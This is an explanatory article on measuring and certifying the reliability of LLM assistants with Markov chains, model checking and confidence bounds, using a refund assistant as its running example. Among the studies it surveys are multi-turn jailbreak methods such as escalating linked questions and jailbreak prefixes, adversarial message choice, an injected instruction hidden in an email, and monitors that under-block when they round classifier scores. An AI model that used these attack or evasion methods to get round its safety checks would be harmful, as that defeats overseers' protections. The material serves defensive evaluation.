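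Meggendorfer and colleagues save samples by treating a group of states as a single step when only which exit the process takes matters. Collect and Confirm form such a group, with one entry and two exits, Error and Correct end. The shop therefore needs to estimate only one probability, which it can do by counting wrong refunds in whole conversations. With this and other improvements, the team matched the precision of the usual method on nine benchmark problems using between 0.7% and 54% of the samples.

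### When the chain is worth the trouble

The chain can require far fewer test conversations when a failure takes several unlikely steps. Suppose better extraction has reduced wrong orders to less than one in 1,000, and the shop adds a second check that misses fewer than one wrong order in 1,000. A wrong order then gets past both less than once in a million conversations. Showing this by counting failures in whole conversations would take 3 million clean runs. Testing the two parts separately, with the permitted 5% chance of error split equally between them, would take about 3,700 clean tests of each, or 7,400 in total.

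The multiplication is valid only if the second rate comes from messages that the first step misread. A message that the language model misreads may well cause the second check to fail too. Collecting 3,700 real misreadings would take at least 3.7 million conversations, which cancels the saving. The shop could instead attach wrong orders to ordinary messages, but those errors may be easier to catch than real misreadings.

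Rare states cause a similar problem in any learned chain. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (2016) calculates how many visits each state needs for a given precision, so the least visited state determines how much data to collect. It suggests accepting larger errors in states that the system rarely enters.

A chain also lets the shop reuse its data. If the developer rewrites only the Confirm prompt, the shop can remeasure Confirm and keep its figures for Collect, provided customers arrive at Confirm in the same way as before. The chain can also include customers' choices, such as the hostile wording that raised the risk to 39%, whereas a count of whole conversations gives only the average over the mix of wordings in the sample.

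These uses depend on the chain's assumption that history doesn't matter. Suppose customers who have failed once in Collect are more likely to get a wrong refund on their next attempt. If the shop averages over all attempts in complete conversations, the chain still gives the right overall estimate, because the average includes those later errors. But if the shop measures Collect only on opening messages, or uses the average to predict what happens after it bans second attempts, the answer will be wrong. Attempts within a conversation are also no longer independent, so the intervals may be too narrow.

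### Simulating a therapy session

In *Do You Understand How I Feel?*, Dettori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches for therapy chatbots. They estimate a formal model from recorded dialogues, then run it many times instead of solving equations.

The formal model is a pair of stochastic hybrid automata, one for the therapist and one for the patient. Each has states and random transitions, like a Markov chain, but also quantities that change continuously over time. Here the states are phases of the session, and the quantity is the patient's valence, or how pleasant their emotion is. In each phase, a speaker performs a dialogue act, such as asking or informing, and the session moves to the next phase. The probabilities are relative frequencies from MEMO, a collection of counselling dialogues.

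The team used UPPAAL SMC to compare three ways for the therapist to choose the next act: choosing at random, following the frequencies found in the dialogues, or picking the act that most improves the patient's valence.

| Requirement | Best for valence | Random | As in the dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist uses sympathetic reasoning at some point | 74–84% | 67–77% | 67–77% |
| The session ends with the patient in a sufficiently positive state | 20–29% | 17–26% | 10–19% |
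| The patient stays in a sufficiently positive state for a minimum time | 94–100% | 86–95% | 91–99% |

Dettori and colleagues conclude that the valence strategy meets every requirement with higher probability. Its intervals are the highest in each row, but they overlap with those of the other strategies in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the end of the session, where it clearly beats the frequencies from the dialogues. More simulations could settle the other five comparisons, and they would take little computing time because each run only draws random numbers.

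More simulations would not correct errors in the transition probabilities estimated from MEMO. The intervals in the table cover only simulation error, because they are calculated as if those probabilities were exact. If MEMO contained only a few examples of some transition, the intervals would not include the resulting uncertainty, whereas a chain with interval probabilities would. The study is preliminary, and the team has not yet built the part that would use a chosen strategy to suggest a chatbot's replies.

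### Certifying whole conversations

Rules about harmful replies also require tests of whole conversations. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes sessions that become unsafe even though every message passes a filter that scores one turn at a time. Multiplying worst-case bounds for single turns gives a valid bound for the conversation, but the bound weakens quickly as turns are added. If every turn is safe with probability at least 99%, the guarantee for 20 turns is only about 82%. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to get a tighter bound by grouping similar points in a conversation, then bounding the risk within each group and in the moves between groups.

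C³LLM avoids the multiplication by sampling complete conversations. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) took 68 harmful requests from a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, they had language models write related but milder questions and kept 100 of them. They linked two questions if their meanings were similar but not nearly identical.

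A conversation consists of five questions, chosen in one of four ways:

- **Random.** Each question comes from anywhere in the set, and with probability 0.2 a jailbreak (text meant to switch off the model's safety training) precedes it.
- **Linked.** Each question is a neighbour of the one before, with no repeats.
- **Linked with a harmful ending.** The last question must be close to the original request.
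- **Adaptive.** After a refusal, the next question tends to be milder. After an answer, it tends to be closer to the request.

The team sampled 50 conversations for each combination of request and method, had GPT-4o judge whether the language model had given a harmful answer, and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The following are the median bounds for cybercrime under two of the methods:

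| Language model | Random, with jailbreaks | Linked, with a harmful ending |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7% | 0.1–11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3–21% | 20–47% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 9–31% | 31–60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37–66% | 43–72% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 53–81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72–94% | 54–81% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking. The lower bounds are strong evidence of risk for such a small sample. Fifty conversations with DeepSeek-R1 were enough to put the typical rate of harmful conversations above 70% under the jailbreak method. The upper bounds are much weaker evidence of safety, since the bound is still 7.1% when none of the 50 conversations contains a harmful answer.

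The results also depend heavily on how the questions are chosen. When the questions are linked, the median bounds for Claude Sonnet 4 rise from 3–21% to 20–47%, while those for DeepSeek-R1 fall. Likewise, a claim that the refund assistant's error rate is below 1% would be incomplete without a description of the simulated customers.

Wang and colleagues compared their bounds with the share of harmful answers they got by asking each question on its own. For DeepSeek-R1, the lower bound exceeded that share by more than five percentage points in 157 of 160 cybercrime tests. Some of that gap arises because a conversation of five questions has five chances to produce a harmful answer. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of being harmful, 41% of conversations would contain at least one. A fairer comparison used fixed sequences of five questions, and the bound exceeded the observed share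 by that margin in only 22 tests.

Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate. With 68 requests and four methods, each language model has 272 intervals, so up to about 14 may miss. These errors affect the medians less than they would affect a search for the single worst case.

### A language for the specifications

A test of this kind is a program, and a mistake in the program can invalidate the statistics. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a small language for writing such tests. A Lumos program first sets the permitted error δ, the number of samples and the statistical method, then describes how to draw one random conversation, and ends with the condition to count. For the linked method from C³LLM with three questions, the program draws a question, then an unused neighbour, then another, and sends each to the language model with the conversation so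 far. It counts the run as a success if a judge finds all three answers safe.

Lumos runs these lines afresh for each sample, which keeps the samples independent. Any outside tool must also keep no memory between runs and must not change its behaviour during the test, but Lumos cannot check either condition. A judge that stores earlier verdicts breaks the first condition, and a hosted judge breaks the second if its provider updates it during the test.

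Chaudhary and colleagues also used the language to test models that interpret images from a driving simulator, with 200 samples per test. Qwen2-VL correctly identified that a right turn was possible in 78–88% of clear-weather scenes, but in only 3–10% of scenes with heavy rain. The reported clear-weather rate of 83.2% is impossible with 200 yes-or-no answers, so the sample size for that test may have been different.

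Their privacy test is closer to what the shop needs for Confirm, because it extends BEAVER's bounds from one exact prompt to an average over many. In Lumos, a program can draw random prompts, run BEAVER on each, and calculate a confidence interval for the average of the bounds. Clopper-Pearson doesn't apply because the results are numbers between 0 and 1 rather than successes and failures. Lumos instead uses the empirical Bernstein method, which bases the margin of error on how much the numbers vary.

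The team ran ten such tests, each with 50 prompts designed to extract a private email address. The average bounds on the probability that Qwen3-4B would keep the address private were 52% and 76%. When the team sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default settings, the interval was 94–99%. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the difference to those settings, so the shop would have to run BEAVER with the same settings as its live assistant.

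## When do measured probabilities stop describing real conversations?

The confidence interval around the 3.3% risk of a wrong refund accounts for the small sample, but it is valid only if the underlying probabilities are fixed, and they may not be. They can depend on what happened earlier in the conversation, they can change after the test, and an attacker can choose messages that make errors much more likely. In each case, a larger sample of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

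### The same state after a different history

The refund chain relies on the Markov assumption that the next step depends only on the present state. The controller satisfies this assumption because its guards check only the recorded state. The language model usually violates it because the controller sends it the whole transcript with each call. Two customers can both be in Confirm, one after a smooth exchange and the other after a dispute over which order they meant, and the language model will get a different prompt for each.

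Suppose the probability of moving from Confirm to Error is 0.01 on a customer's first visit, but 0.10 on every later one. The probability of a correct refund on those later visits falls from 0.95 to 0.86, and nothing else changes. Write *c*₂ and *f*₂ for the risk from Collect and Confirm once the customer has gone back from Confirm to Collect:

*c*₂ = 0.90 *f*₂ + 0.08 *c*₂ + 0.02

*f*₂ = 0.04 *c*₂ + 0.10

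This gives *c*₂ = 0.11 / 0.884 ≈ 0.124. A new customer's first visit to Confirm carries a risk of 0.04 *c*₂ + 0.01 ≈ 0.015, so the risk at the start of the conversation is (0.90 × 0.015 + 0.02) / 0.92 ≈ 0.036.

The total risk rises only from 3.3% to 3.6%, because about 4% of conversations go back from Confirm to Collect. But a customer who does go back faces a 12.4% chance of a wrong refund.

The shop could easily miss this. If it pools all visits to Confirm, it measures an error probability of about 0.0135, and the chain gives the correct overall risk of 3.6%. But the chain also gives 3.6% for a customer who has just gone back to Collect, which is far too low. It meets the earlier requirement that the risk from Confirm never exceed 2% because the pooled figure is 1.5%, even though the true risk on a second visit is 10.5%.

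We can fix this by splitting Collect and Confirm into two copies each, one for customers who have never gone back and one for those who have. The new states need their own data, but a thousand conversations contain only about 40 later visits to Confirm, so observing 1,000 such visits would take about 25,000 conversations.

### How much does history matter in practice?

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly language models tend to repeat their own behaviour. They asked three open-weight models long series of related questions and noted whether each answer showed a given behaviour, such as refusing. They then estimated a Markov chain with two states, "behaviour present" and "behaviour absent". If earlier answers had no influence, a refusal would be equally likely whether or not the model had just refused, and the chain's two probabilities of staying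 in the same state would add up to 1.

On one set of unsafe requests, the models refused after 90% of refusals but after only 33% of answers. The probability of repeating the previous behavior was therefore 0.90 after a refusal and 0.67 after an answer, and these sum to 1.57. Across six datasets, the sum ranged from 1.12 to 1.59.

Some of this comes from the order of the questions. The team placed similar questions next to each other, and even a model with no memory would tend to refuse two similar requests in a row. In a fairer test on Llama 3.1, the team kept the question fixed and varied what the model had done just before. The sum then lay between 1.03 and 1.20, which suggests a real but modest effect. Answers two and three turns back also had some influence, so adding only the last answer to the state would not capture the whole effect.

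Mistakes can spread in the same way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model makes more mistakes when it sees its own earlier ones in the transcript. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same paper found that larger models were just as susceptible, but that the effect disappeared when the model reasoned before answering. The shop should be cautious about relying on reasoning to prevent the problem, because the task was only to keep a simple running total. Simhi and colleagues also found repetition in GPT-5, which does reason, when they tested whether it deferred to the user's opinion (a sum of 1.23).

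Sometimes the controller cannot record the relevant history. In *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) use a hidden Markov model in which a session has an unobserved condition that persists from task to task and affects the chance of success. They infer this condition from runs of successes and failures. Their experiments with Claude and OpenAI models suggest that ignoring this dependence between tasks makes reliability estimates overconfident. However, the hidden conditions have no predefined meaning, so it is not obvious what a guard in the controller should test.

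### The exact chain is too large to use

A language model can be described exactly as a Markov chain. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) treats the entire text in the model's context window as the state. Each transition adds one token and, once the window is full, drops the oldest. The next token's probabilities depend only on the text in the window, so the Markov assumption holds by construction.

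With a vocabulary of *T* tokens and a window of *K* tokens, the chain has

*T* + *T*² + … + *T*ᴷ

states. Zekri and colleagues could write out the whole chain for a toy model with two tokens and a window of three, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, they put the number of possible transitions at about 10⁹⁶³². No checker could list them, and no test could visit more than a negligible share.

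Even this chain covers only the text that the language model writes. When the customer sends a message, the context jumps to a new state, and the model's own probabilities don't describe that jump.

The refund chain groups this large set of contexts into a few states. The grouping is exact only if all contexts within a state have the same probability of moving to any given other state. Otherwise, the 0.02 in Collect is an average over the contexts that occurred during the test, weighted by how often each occurred. Some customers face a much higher risk than this average. The average also changes whenever the mix of contexts changes, even if the language model stays the same.

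### Testing the assumption on logs

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from an agent's logs and then tests whether the chain fits them. It works in four steps:

1. Describe each logged step by a list of numbers, based for example on the tool, any error code and whether the step was a retry.
2. Group similar steps into clusters, which become the states.
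3. Count the transitions between states and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. Run two tests, and reject the chain if it fails either one.

The third step uses smoothing, which adds 1 to every count so that no transition gets a probability of zero. With *m* states plus the two outcomes, success and failure, the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* is

(*c*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*c*ᵢ + *m* + 2)

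where *c*ᵢⱼ is the number of times the logs show that move and *c*ᵢ is the number of moves out of *i*. For the two states Collect and Confirm, 100 visits to Confirm with no errors would give an error probability of 1/104, or about 1%. That is more sensible than zero, but it isn't an upper limit. The 95% upper bound after 100 clean trials is about 3%.

Smoothing also gives a positive probability to transitions that the controller forbids. Smoothing over all seven states of the refund assistant would make a jump from Start to Refund possible, which contradicts the earlier proof. The shop should smooth only over transitions that exist in the controller.

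One of the two tests looks for memory. It compares the chain with a second-order chain, whose probabilities depend on the last two states, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

ΔAIC = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(*k*₂ − *k*₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probability of the logs under each chain, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of parameters, which are the estimated probabilities in each chain. The simpler chain passes if ΔAIC is positive, which means the extra memory improves the fit too little to justify the extra parameters. The other test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, checks whether successful runs take as many steps as the chain predicts.

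Both tests are necessary. On 15 artificial sets of logs with second-order memory, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the chains and the AIC test rejected all of them. On 30 sets without such memory, the combined procedure correctly accepted every chain.

The AIC test would still miss the problem in Confirm. In the refund chain, Collect always comes right before Confirm, so a second-order chain assigns the same probabilities to first and later visits and fits no better. Comparing the error rates of first and later visits would reveal the problem. In 1,000 conversations, about four of the 40 later visits to Confirm would end in an error. If the error rate were 1%, four or more errors would occur in less than one in a thousand sets of 40 visits. But someone would have to suspect that later visits are different before making that comparison.

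The main validation used seven artificial agent systems. For each one, the researchers generated 400 logs from a known Markov chain with added noise, fitted TraceToChain to half of them, and predicted what fraction of the runs in the other half would succeed within a given number of steps. The largest gap between the predicted and actual fractions was 0.053, and the median of the seven systems' largest gaps was 0.048. With 200 test logs per system, chance alone could explain gaps of that size.

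This shows that the program can recover a Markov chain from logs that one produced, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. The researchers leave raw logs from benchmarks such as SWE-bench and τ-bench to future work. An error of five percentage points would also be too large for the shop, whose total risk is 3.3%.

### Letting a program choose the states

If a chain fails such a test, the shop needs better states. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning them from logs. Its program records an agent's variables at each tool call and builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has written any files yet. Each endpoint of the tree becomes a state. The program then counts the transitions between states to build a Markov decision process, and uses the model checker Storm to calculate the probabilities of success and failure.

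The design's refinement step automates what the shop did by hand when it added "amount above €500" to its formal model. If Storm reports a path to a failure and no log contains that path, the states are probably too coarse. The program finds the point where the path stops matching the logs and splits the state there.

Koohestani and colleagues have not yet implemented this step. They tested the unrefined version on simulated file operations, with 1,000 ordinary logs and 1,000 altered ones. It detected runs of unusual length and runs with an unusual balance of reading and writing, but it raised many false alarms about the balance. The team takes these false alarms as a sign that some states were too broad.

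The decision tree would not separate first from later visits to Confirm either, because it is built from the questions that best predict the next tool call. A real yes and a misread refusal both lead to a payment, so the payment tool is the next call in 96% of both first visits (0.95 + 0.01) and later ones (0.86 + 0.10). A question about earlier refusals would not improve the prediction. Koohestani and colleagues chose to predict the next tool call because logs always contain it. To find states that differ in risk, the shop would need logs in which someone has marked the wrong refunds.

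### Sending the language model only the recorded state

Another approach is to change the system to make the assumption more accurate. In Confirm, the controller could leave out the transcript and send only the order number, the amount, the question and the customer's latest reply. An earlier misunderstanding could then no longer directly influence the answer.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that runs engineering simulations. The agent saves its progress in structured files, and the software builds a new, compact prompt from them at each transition of a state machine. The agent passed 16 of 18 runs on six benchmark problems, and the prompt stayed within a limited size however long the run became. The agent can still look up older records, so its next step may depend on more than the new prompt.

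Leaving out history also has a drawback. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* reports that a model kept working correctly for longer when its context included fewer of its past turns, but that task never required information from older turns. A refund conversation might require it. If a customer replies "no, the one I mentioned first", a language model without the transcript can't identify the order. The controller would have to record every order mentioned or prompt the customer again.

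The customer also remembers the conversation, and after being misunderstood may write a shorter, angrier or more confusing reply, which becomes part of the new prompt. The later error rate could therefore remain at 0.10 even though the language model has no access to the earlier turns.

Later visits to Collect can be riskier even if earlier visits have no effect on them. Suppose 10% of customers write unclearly and go back from Confirm to Collect 22% of the time, while the rest do so 2% of the time. The average is still 4%, as in the chain, but the unclear writers make up 55% of those who go back. The second visit is riskier because it includes a larger share of these customers, whose messages are harder to read on every visit.

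Calculating the probability of an outcome over a whole conversation requires modelling the customer as well as the language model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), which estimates the probability of rare harmful answers to single messages, notes that extending its method to conversations would require modelling how a user responds. The alternative is to treat the customer's messages as choices without assigned probabilities in a Markov decision process. This covers a customer with any kind of memory, but it gives the worst-case probability instead of the expected one.

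### New versions, new prompts and new customers

A measured probability describes one version of the language model, one set of prompts and one population of customers. If any of these changes, the 3.3% may no longer be accurate, but the proofs under the arbitrary-output assumption still hold because they don't use the probabilities.

| What changes | What the shop must do again |
|---|---|
| Version of the language model | Measure every probability in Collect and Confirm |
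| Prompt in Confirm | Measure Confirm, and also later visits to Collect if the transcript includes what the assistant wrote in Confirm |
| Mix of customers | Measure how common each kind of customer is, and check that each kind still writes in the same way |
| Transitions or guards in the controller | Repeat the proofs, and measure any state that customers now reach by a different route |

A change in customers is the easiest to overlook, because the shop's software, language model and prompts all stay the same. Suppose the model extracts the wrong order for 8% of customers with two recent orders and 0.5% of customers with only one. If 20% of customers have two, the average error rate is 2%, which is the 0.02 in the chain. If half of customers have two after a big sale, the average rises to 4.25%, and the total risk of a wrong refund rises from 3.3% to 5.8%.

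Reliability engineers call the mix of tasks in real use an operational profile. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues combine the measured success rates for each type of task, weighting each rate by how often that type occurs. A shop could have predicted the 5.8% without running a new test if it had recorded separate error rates for the two kinds of customer instead of only the single figure of 0.02.

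A chain can also show where a change would do the most damage. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a formula that multiplies how often a run visits a state by how much a changed transition there affects the outcome. By the same reasoning, each additional percentage point of error in the refund assistant's Confirm state adds about 1.02 points to the total risk, because an average conversation visits Confirm 1.02 times. In Collect, each additional point adds about 1.12. These figures can help the shop decide what to test first after an update, but they can't predict how much the update will change the error rates.

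The graph of possible steps may be more stable than the probabilities. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) extracted a single state machine from the logs of four language models doing customer-service tasks in the benchmark tau2-bench, and it could replay the logs of all four. The team concludes that the surrounding software shapes the order of steps more than the language model does. The evidence would be stronger if they had built the machine from three models' logs and tested it on the fourth's. Even with the same graph, two models can differ tenfold in how often they take the branch to a wrong refund.

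Cho and colleagues also calculate how many logs it takes to see every transition at least once. If there are *r* transitions and the rarest appears in a fraction *p* of conversations, then

*N* ≥ ln(*r*/δ) / *p*

conversations are enough, with a probability of at most δ of missing one. For the refund chain's six transitions, with the rarest at about 1%, that is roughly 480 conversations for 95% confidence. A single sighting shows that a transition is possible, but not how often it happens.

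After any such change, the shop should keep the new data separate from the old. If 9,000 visits to Confirm before an update had a 1% error rate and 1,000 visits since had a 5% error rate, the pooled estimate is 1.4%. The TriCEGAR prototype periodically rebuilds its model from a log that only grows, so its estimates would be slow to reflect such a change. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends splitting the logs into segments if either of its tests fails. The simplest precaution is to store the language model version and the prompt with every logged step, though this will not reveal an update the provider makes without changing the version name.

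### When the customer is an attacker

An attacker can look for the histories and messages that the language model handles worst. In the earlier worst-case calculation, the risk was 39% when the attacker had just one hostile wording available, compared with 3.3% for ordinary customers.

Adding up the average risk of each turn does not solve this problem. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training models to stay safe over many turns, uses the following bound, where *E*ₜ is the event that turn *t* goes wrong:

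P(any turn goes wrong) ≤ P(*E*₁) + P(*E*₂) + … + P(*E*ₖ)

The bound holds however strongly the turns depend on one another. The refund assistant is limited to three repeats, so it calls the language model at most eight times in a conversation. If each of those calls goes wrong in at most 2% of conversations, the chance that at least one goes wrong is at most 16%. But each 2% is an average over ordinary customers' conversation histories. A customer who uses the hostile wording has a 30% chance of a wrong order on the first message alone.

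To cover attackers, the bound for each turn has to hold for every history and every permitted message. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* starts from such a bound. Let *p* be the lowest probability that the next turn is safe, over all safe states of the conversation and all messages the attacker may send. Whatever has happened so far, a conversation that is still safe stays safe for one more turn with probability at least *p*, and for *k* more turns with probability at least *p*ᵏ. The turns don't have to be independent, because *p* already allows for the worst history.

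The paper tries to improve on this bound in two ways. The first is the grouping described earlier, which bases the groups, called modes, on a numerical summary of the whole history. In the paper's example, a conversation of 20 turns has 17 turns within a mode, each at least 98% safe, and three moves between modes, each at least 70% safe. This gives a bound of 0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³, or about 24%. But the attacker decides how often to change the subject, and if all 20 turns were moves between modes, the bound would be less than 0.1%.

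The other improvement uses a property called safety persistence. A system has it if, from any safe state, there is a probability of at least β that the next state is safe and keeps a set fraction of its distance from the unsafe region. The paper concludes that the conversation stays safe with probability at least βᵏ, and calls this better than *p*ᵏ when β is greater than *p*. But under the paper's definitions β can't be greater than *p*, because being safe and keeping a distance is never more likely than just being safe. For LLaMA-2, the paper reports 0.79 for β and 0.78 for *p*, and β can only be higher there because of how the researchers estimated the two values.

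The experiments covered six language models from 2023 and 2024. The certified lower bound on the probability of staying safe for five turns was 55% for GPT-4o and 51% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and for ten turns it was 32% and 28%. The researchers also ran scripted attacks that began with harmless questions and worked up to a harmful one. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of the five-turn attacks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 74%, and no model did worse than its certified bound.

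Real users could easily break these bounds, because the guarantee covers only messages within five character edits of a reference message. That limit poorly describes what people type. It can allow both an answer and its opposite, since "yes" is three edits from "no", yet exclude an ordinary paraphrase such as "go on then", which is at least seven edits from "yes".

The estimates can miss the worst case even among permitted messages. *p* is defined for the worst message, but the procedure samples 100 random edits per mode and measures how many get a safe answer. It can easily miss an edit that gets an unsafe one. The modes come from 500 safe conversations, so they may not include where an attacker would steer the dialogue.

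The scripted attacks were also weaker than a determined person's, because they followed templates written in advance, whereas a person can adapt to each answer. The paper cites work in which human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against deployed defences, and in which an adaptive version of the same escalating attack succeeded almost every time in fewer than ten turns. Those studies used other systems, but success rates that high would leave fewer than 30% of conversations safe, well below the 55% certified for GPT-4o over five turns. The theorem would still be true, because it wouldn't cover those attackers' messages.

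The shop can restrict what the customer sends, which a general-purpose chatbot cannot do. If Confirm showed two buttons instead of reading free text, the language model could not misread a refusal, and the ordinary risk would fall from 3.3% to 2.3%. The worst case would fall only from 39% to 38%, because the hostile wording takes effect in Collect. Removing that risk as well would require Collect to show a list of the customer's orders and let code calculate the amount, so that the language model had no part in deciding which refund to pay.

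## What does a proof mean when a language model decides whether a condition holds?

The shop can prove that its assistant never pays a refund unless the "confirmed" flag is true, but this doesn't prove that the customer agreed, because the flag becomes true whenever the language model classifies the customer's answer as yes. If a customer writes "yes, but not that one" and the model returns yes, the assistant pays a refund the customer didn't agree to, and the trace still satisfies the rule.

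The rule that the shop cares about has two links:

refund paid → confirmed → customer agreed

The search under the arbitrary-output assumption proves the first link. The second is a claim about how well the language model reads customers, and only measurement can support it. The proof does make the measurement simpler. Every refund has the flag set, so

P(refund without agreement) ≤ P(confirmed without agreement)

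and the shop only has to find out how often the flag is wrong. In the refund chain, that happens in about 1% of conversations.

The identity rule is different because code sets "identity checked" by comparing the passcode with the account database. A thief with a stolen passcode would still pass, so the flag doesn't establish who is typing. But the comparison is exact, and the user's phrasing can't change its result.

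### Facts that code can check

Call a proposition interpreted if someone or something has to work out what a piece of language means before the controller can record it. The refund assistant depends on both kinds:

| Proposition | Evidence | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| The passcode matches | Account database | Code |
| The order belongs to this account | Order database | Code |
| The amount is no more than the customer paid | Order database | Code |
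| The payment went through | Payment service's response | Code |
| The customer means this order | Customer's messages | Language model |
| The customer agrees to this refund | Customer's answer | Language model |
| The customer wants a person | Customer's messages | Language model |
| The assistant's reply is true | Assistant's own text | Nothing |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs. Its rules for a shop's customer-service agent rely on recorded state, such as an order's original payment method. Its rules for an airline's agent also depend on the conversation, including the customer's reason for cancelling and whether they asked to check any bags. FORGE's guarantee assumes that the facts it receives are accurate. An accurate payment method requires correct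 code and data, while an accurate cancellation reason also requires a correct reading of what the customer wrote.

Under another FORGE policy, consent to a deletion or cancellation counts only if it appears in the user's original request, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot supply it. This removes one kind of attack, but applying the policy still requires interpreting the request.

The buttons and order list described earlier go further by replacing interpreted propositions with facts that code can check. That isn't always possible. For example, no database records whether a message hints at a confidential client.

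### Two doubtful messages

For propositions like that, a classifier can return a probability instead of a yes or no. If its scores are well calibrated, about 45 of every 100 messages that score 0.45 refer to the client.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how a monitor can go wrong by rounding these scores too early. In its example, an agent tries to send text to an outside service, which the policy forbids if the text depends on any message that refers to a company called XYZ Corp. One message gives unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", and the classifier puts the risk at 0.45. The next message requests a press release based on those figures and scores 0.25. A monitor that rounds each score at 0.50 records "no" for both messages and allows the agent to send the text.

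The policy, however, concerns the chance that at least one message refers to the company. That depends on how the two risks are related:

| Relationship between the two messages | Chance that at least one refers to XYZ Corp |
|---|---|
| The second does so only if the first does | 0.45 |
| Independent | 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875 |
| Never both | 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70 |

A monitor that applies the 0.50 threshold to the combined risk would block the call if the messages were independent. If the relationship between the messages is unknown, the monitor has to allow for a combined risk of 0.70 and would also block the call.

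Lowering the threshold for single messages to 0.40 would also block this call, but the monitor would then block a call that depended on only one message with a risk of 0.45, even though that risk is within the overall limit. It would still allow a call that depended on three messages with risks of 0.35 each, whose combined risk is 0.73 if they are independent.

Assuming independence can be even more misleading when a failure requires two mistakes at once, as with the earlier idea of a second check for wrong orders. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of running the same redaction tool twice on a file to remove confidential data. If the tool fails 10% of the time, the combined failure rate would be 1% if the runs were independent. But the second run will miss whatever the first missed, so the rate remains 10%.

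### Finding the worst relationship

Their method calculates the highest risk that any possible relationship between the uncertain facts could produce. They illustrate it with an agent that redacts confidential data from file A, adds the contents of file B, and sends the result to an outside vendor. A classifier gives file A a 0.9 chance of being sensitive and file B a 0.2 chance. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The outgoing file is sensitive if A was sensitive and the redaction failed, or if B was sensitive.

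If the three facts are independent, the first route has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total risk is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

The exact method treats each combination of true and false facts as a possible world *x* with an unknown probability μ(*x*). A linear program, which is an optimisation problem whose conditions are all linear, then maximises the total probability of the worlds in which the outgoing file is sensitive. The conditions are:

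- every μ(*x*) is at least 0, and together they add up to 1;
- μ(*x*) = 0 for any world that breaks a rule, such as one where B is sensitive but the outgoing file is not;
- for each uncertain input, the worlds in which it is true have a total probability within the range that someone has measured.

The maximum here is 0.300. One set of probabilities that reaches it is:

| A sensitive | B sensitive | Redaction fails | Outgoing file sensitive | Probability |
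|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | No | No | 0.6 |
| No | No | No | No | 0.1 |

The columns are consistent with all three measurements. The probability of a leak cannot exceed 0.300, because a leak requires either a failed redaction (0.1) or a sensitive file B (0.2). A company policy that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more would block this transfer under this method but allow it under the independence calculation.

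The number of worlds doubles with each additional fact, so 30 facts give more than a billion. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a cheaper approximation that keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts being true together. For 30 facts, that is 465 numbers. They first break up long rules so that each has at most two inputs, which lets these numbers express every rule exactly. For instance, if *v* means "*u* or *w*", then

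P(*v*) = P(*u*) + P(*w*) − P(*u* and *w*)

The numbers form a matrix *M*, in which *M*ᵢⱼ is the probability that facts *i* and *j* are both true, and fact 0 is always true. For any weights *a*ᵢ, the sum of *a*ᵢ*a*ⱼ*M*ᵢⱼ over all pairs is the average of a square, so it cannot be negative. This additional condition rules out many impossible matrices, and an optimisation problem that includes it is called a semidefinite program.

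The approximation never understates the worst-case risk. Any real set of probabilities for the worlds produces a permitted matrix with the same risk, so the maximum over matrices is at least the exact maximum. Some permitted matrices correspond to no real set of probabilities, and these can make the calculated risk too high. The monitor may then block a safe action, but if the calculated risk is below the limit, the exact worst case is too.

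### What the benchmarks measured

The team tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands from the Intercode benchmark and 377 agent runs from ATBench. They calculated the exact worst case for each run with the linear program and counted the run as risky if that figure exceeded a limit. The following results are for a limit of 0.5:

| Method | Intercode: risky runs blocked | Intercode: blocks that were justified | ATBench: risky runs blocked | ATBench: blocks that were justified |
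|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Praline, an earlier worst-case tool | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
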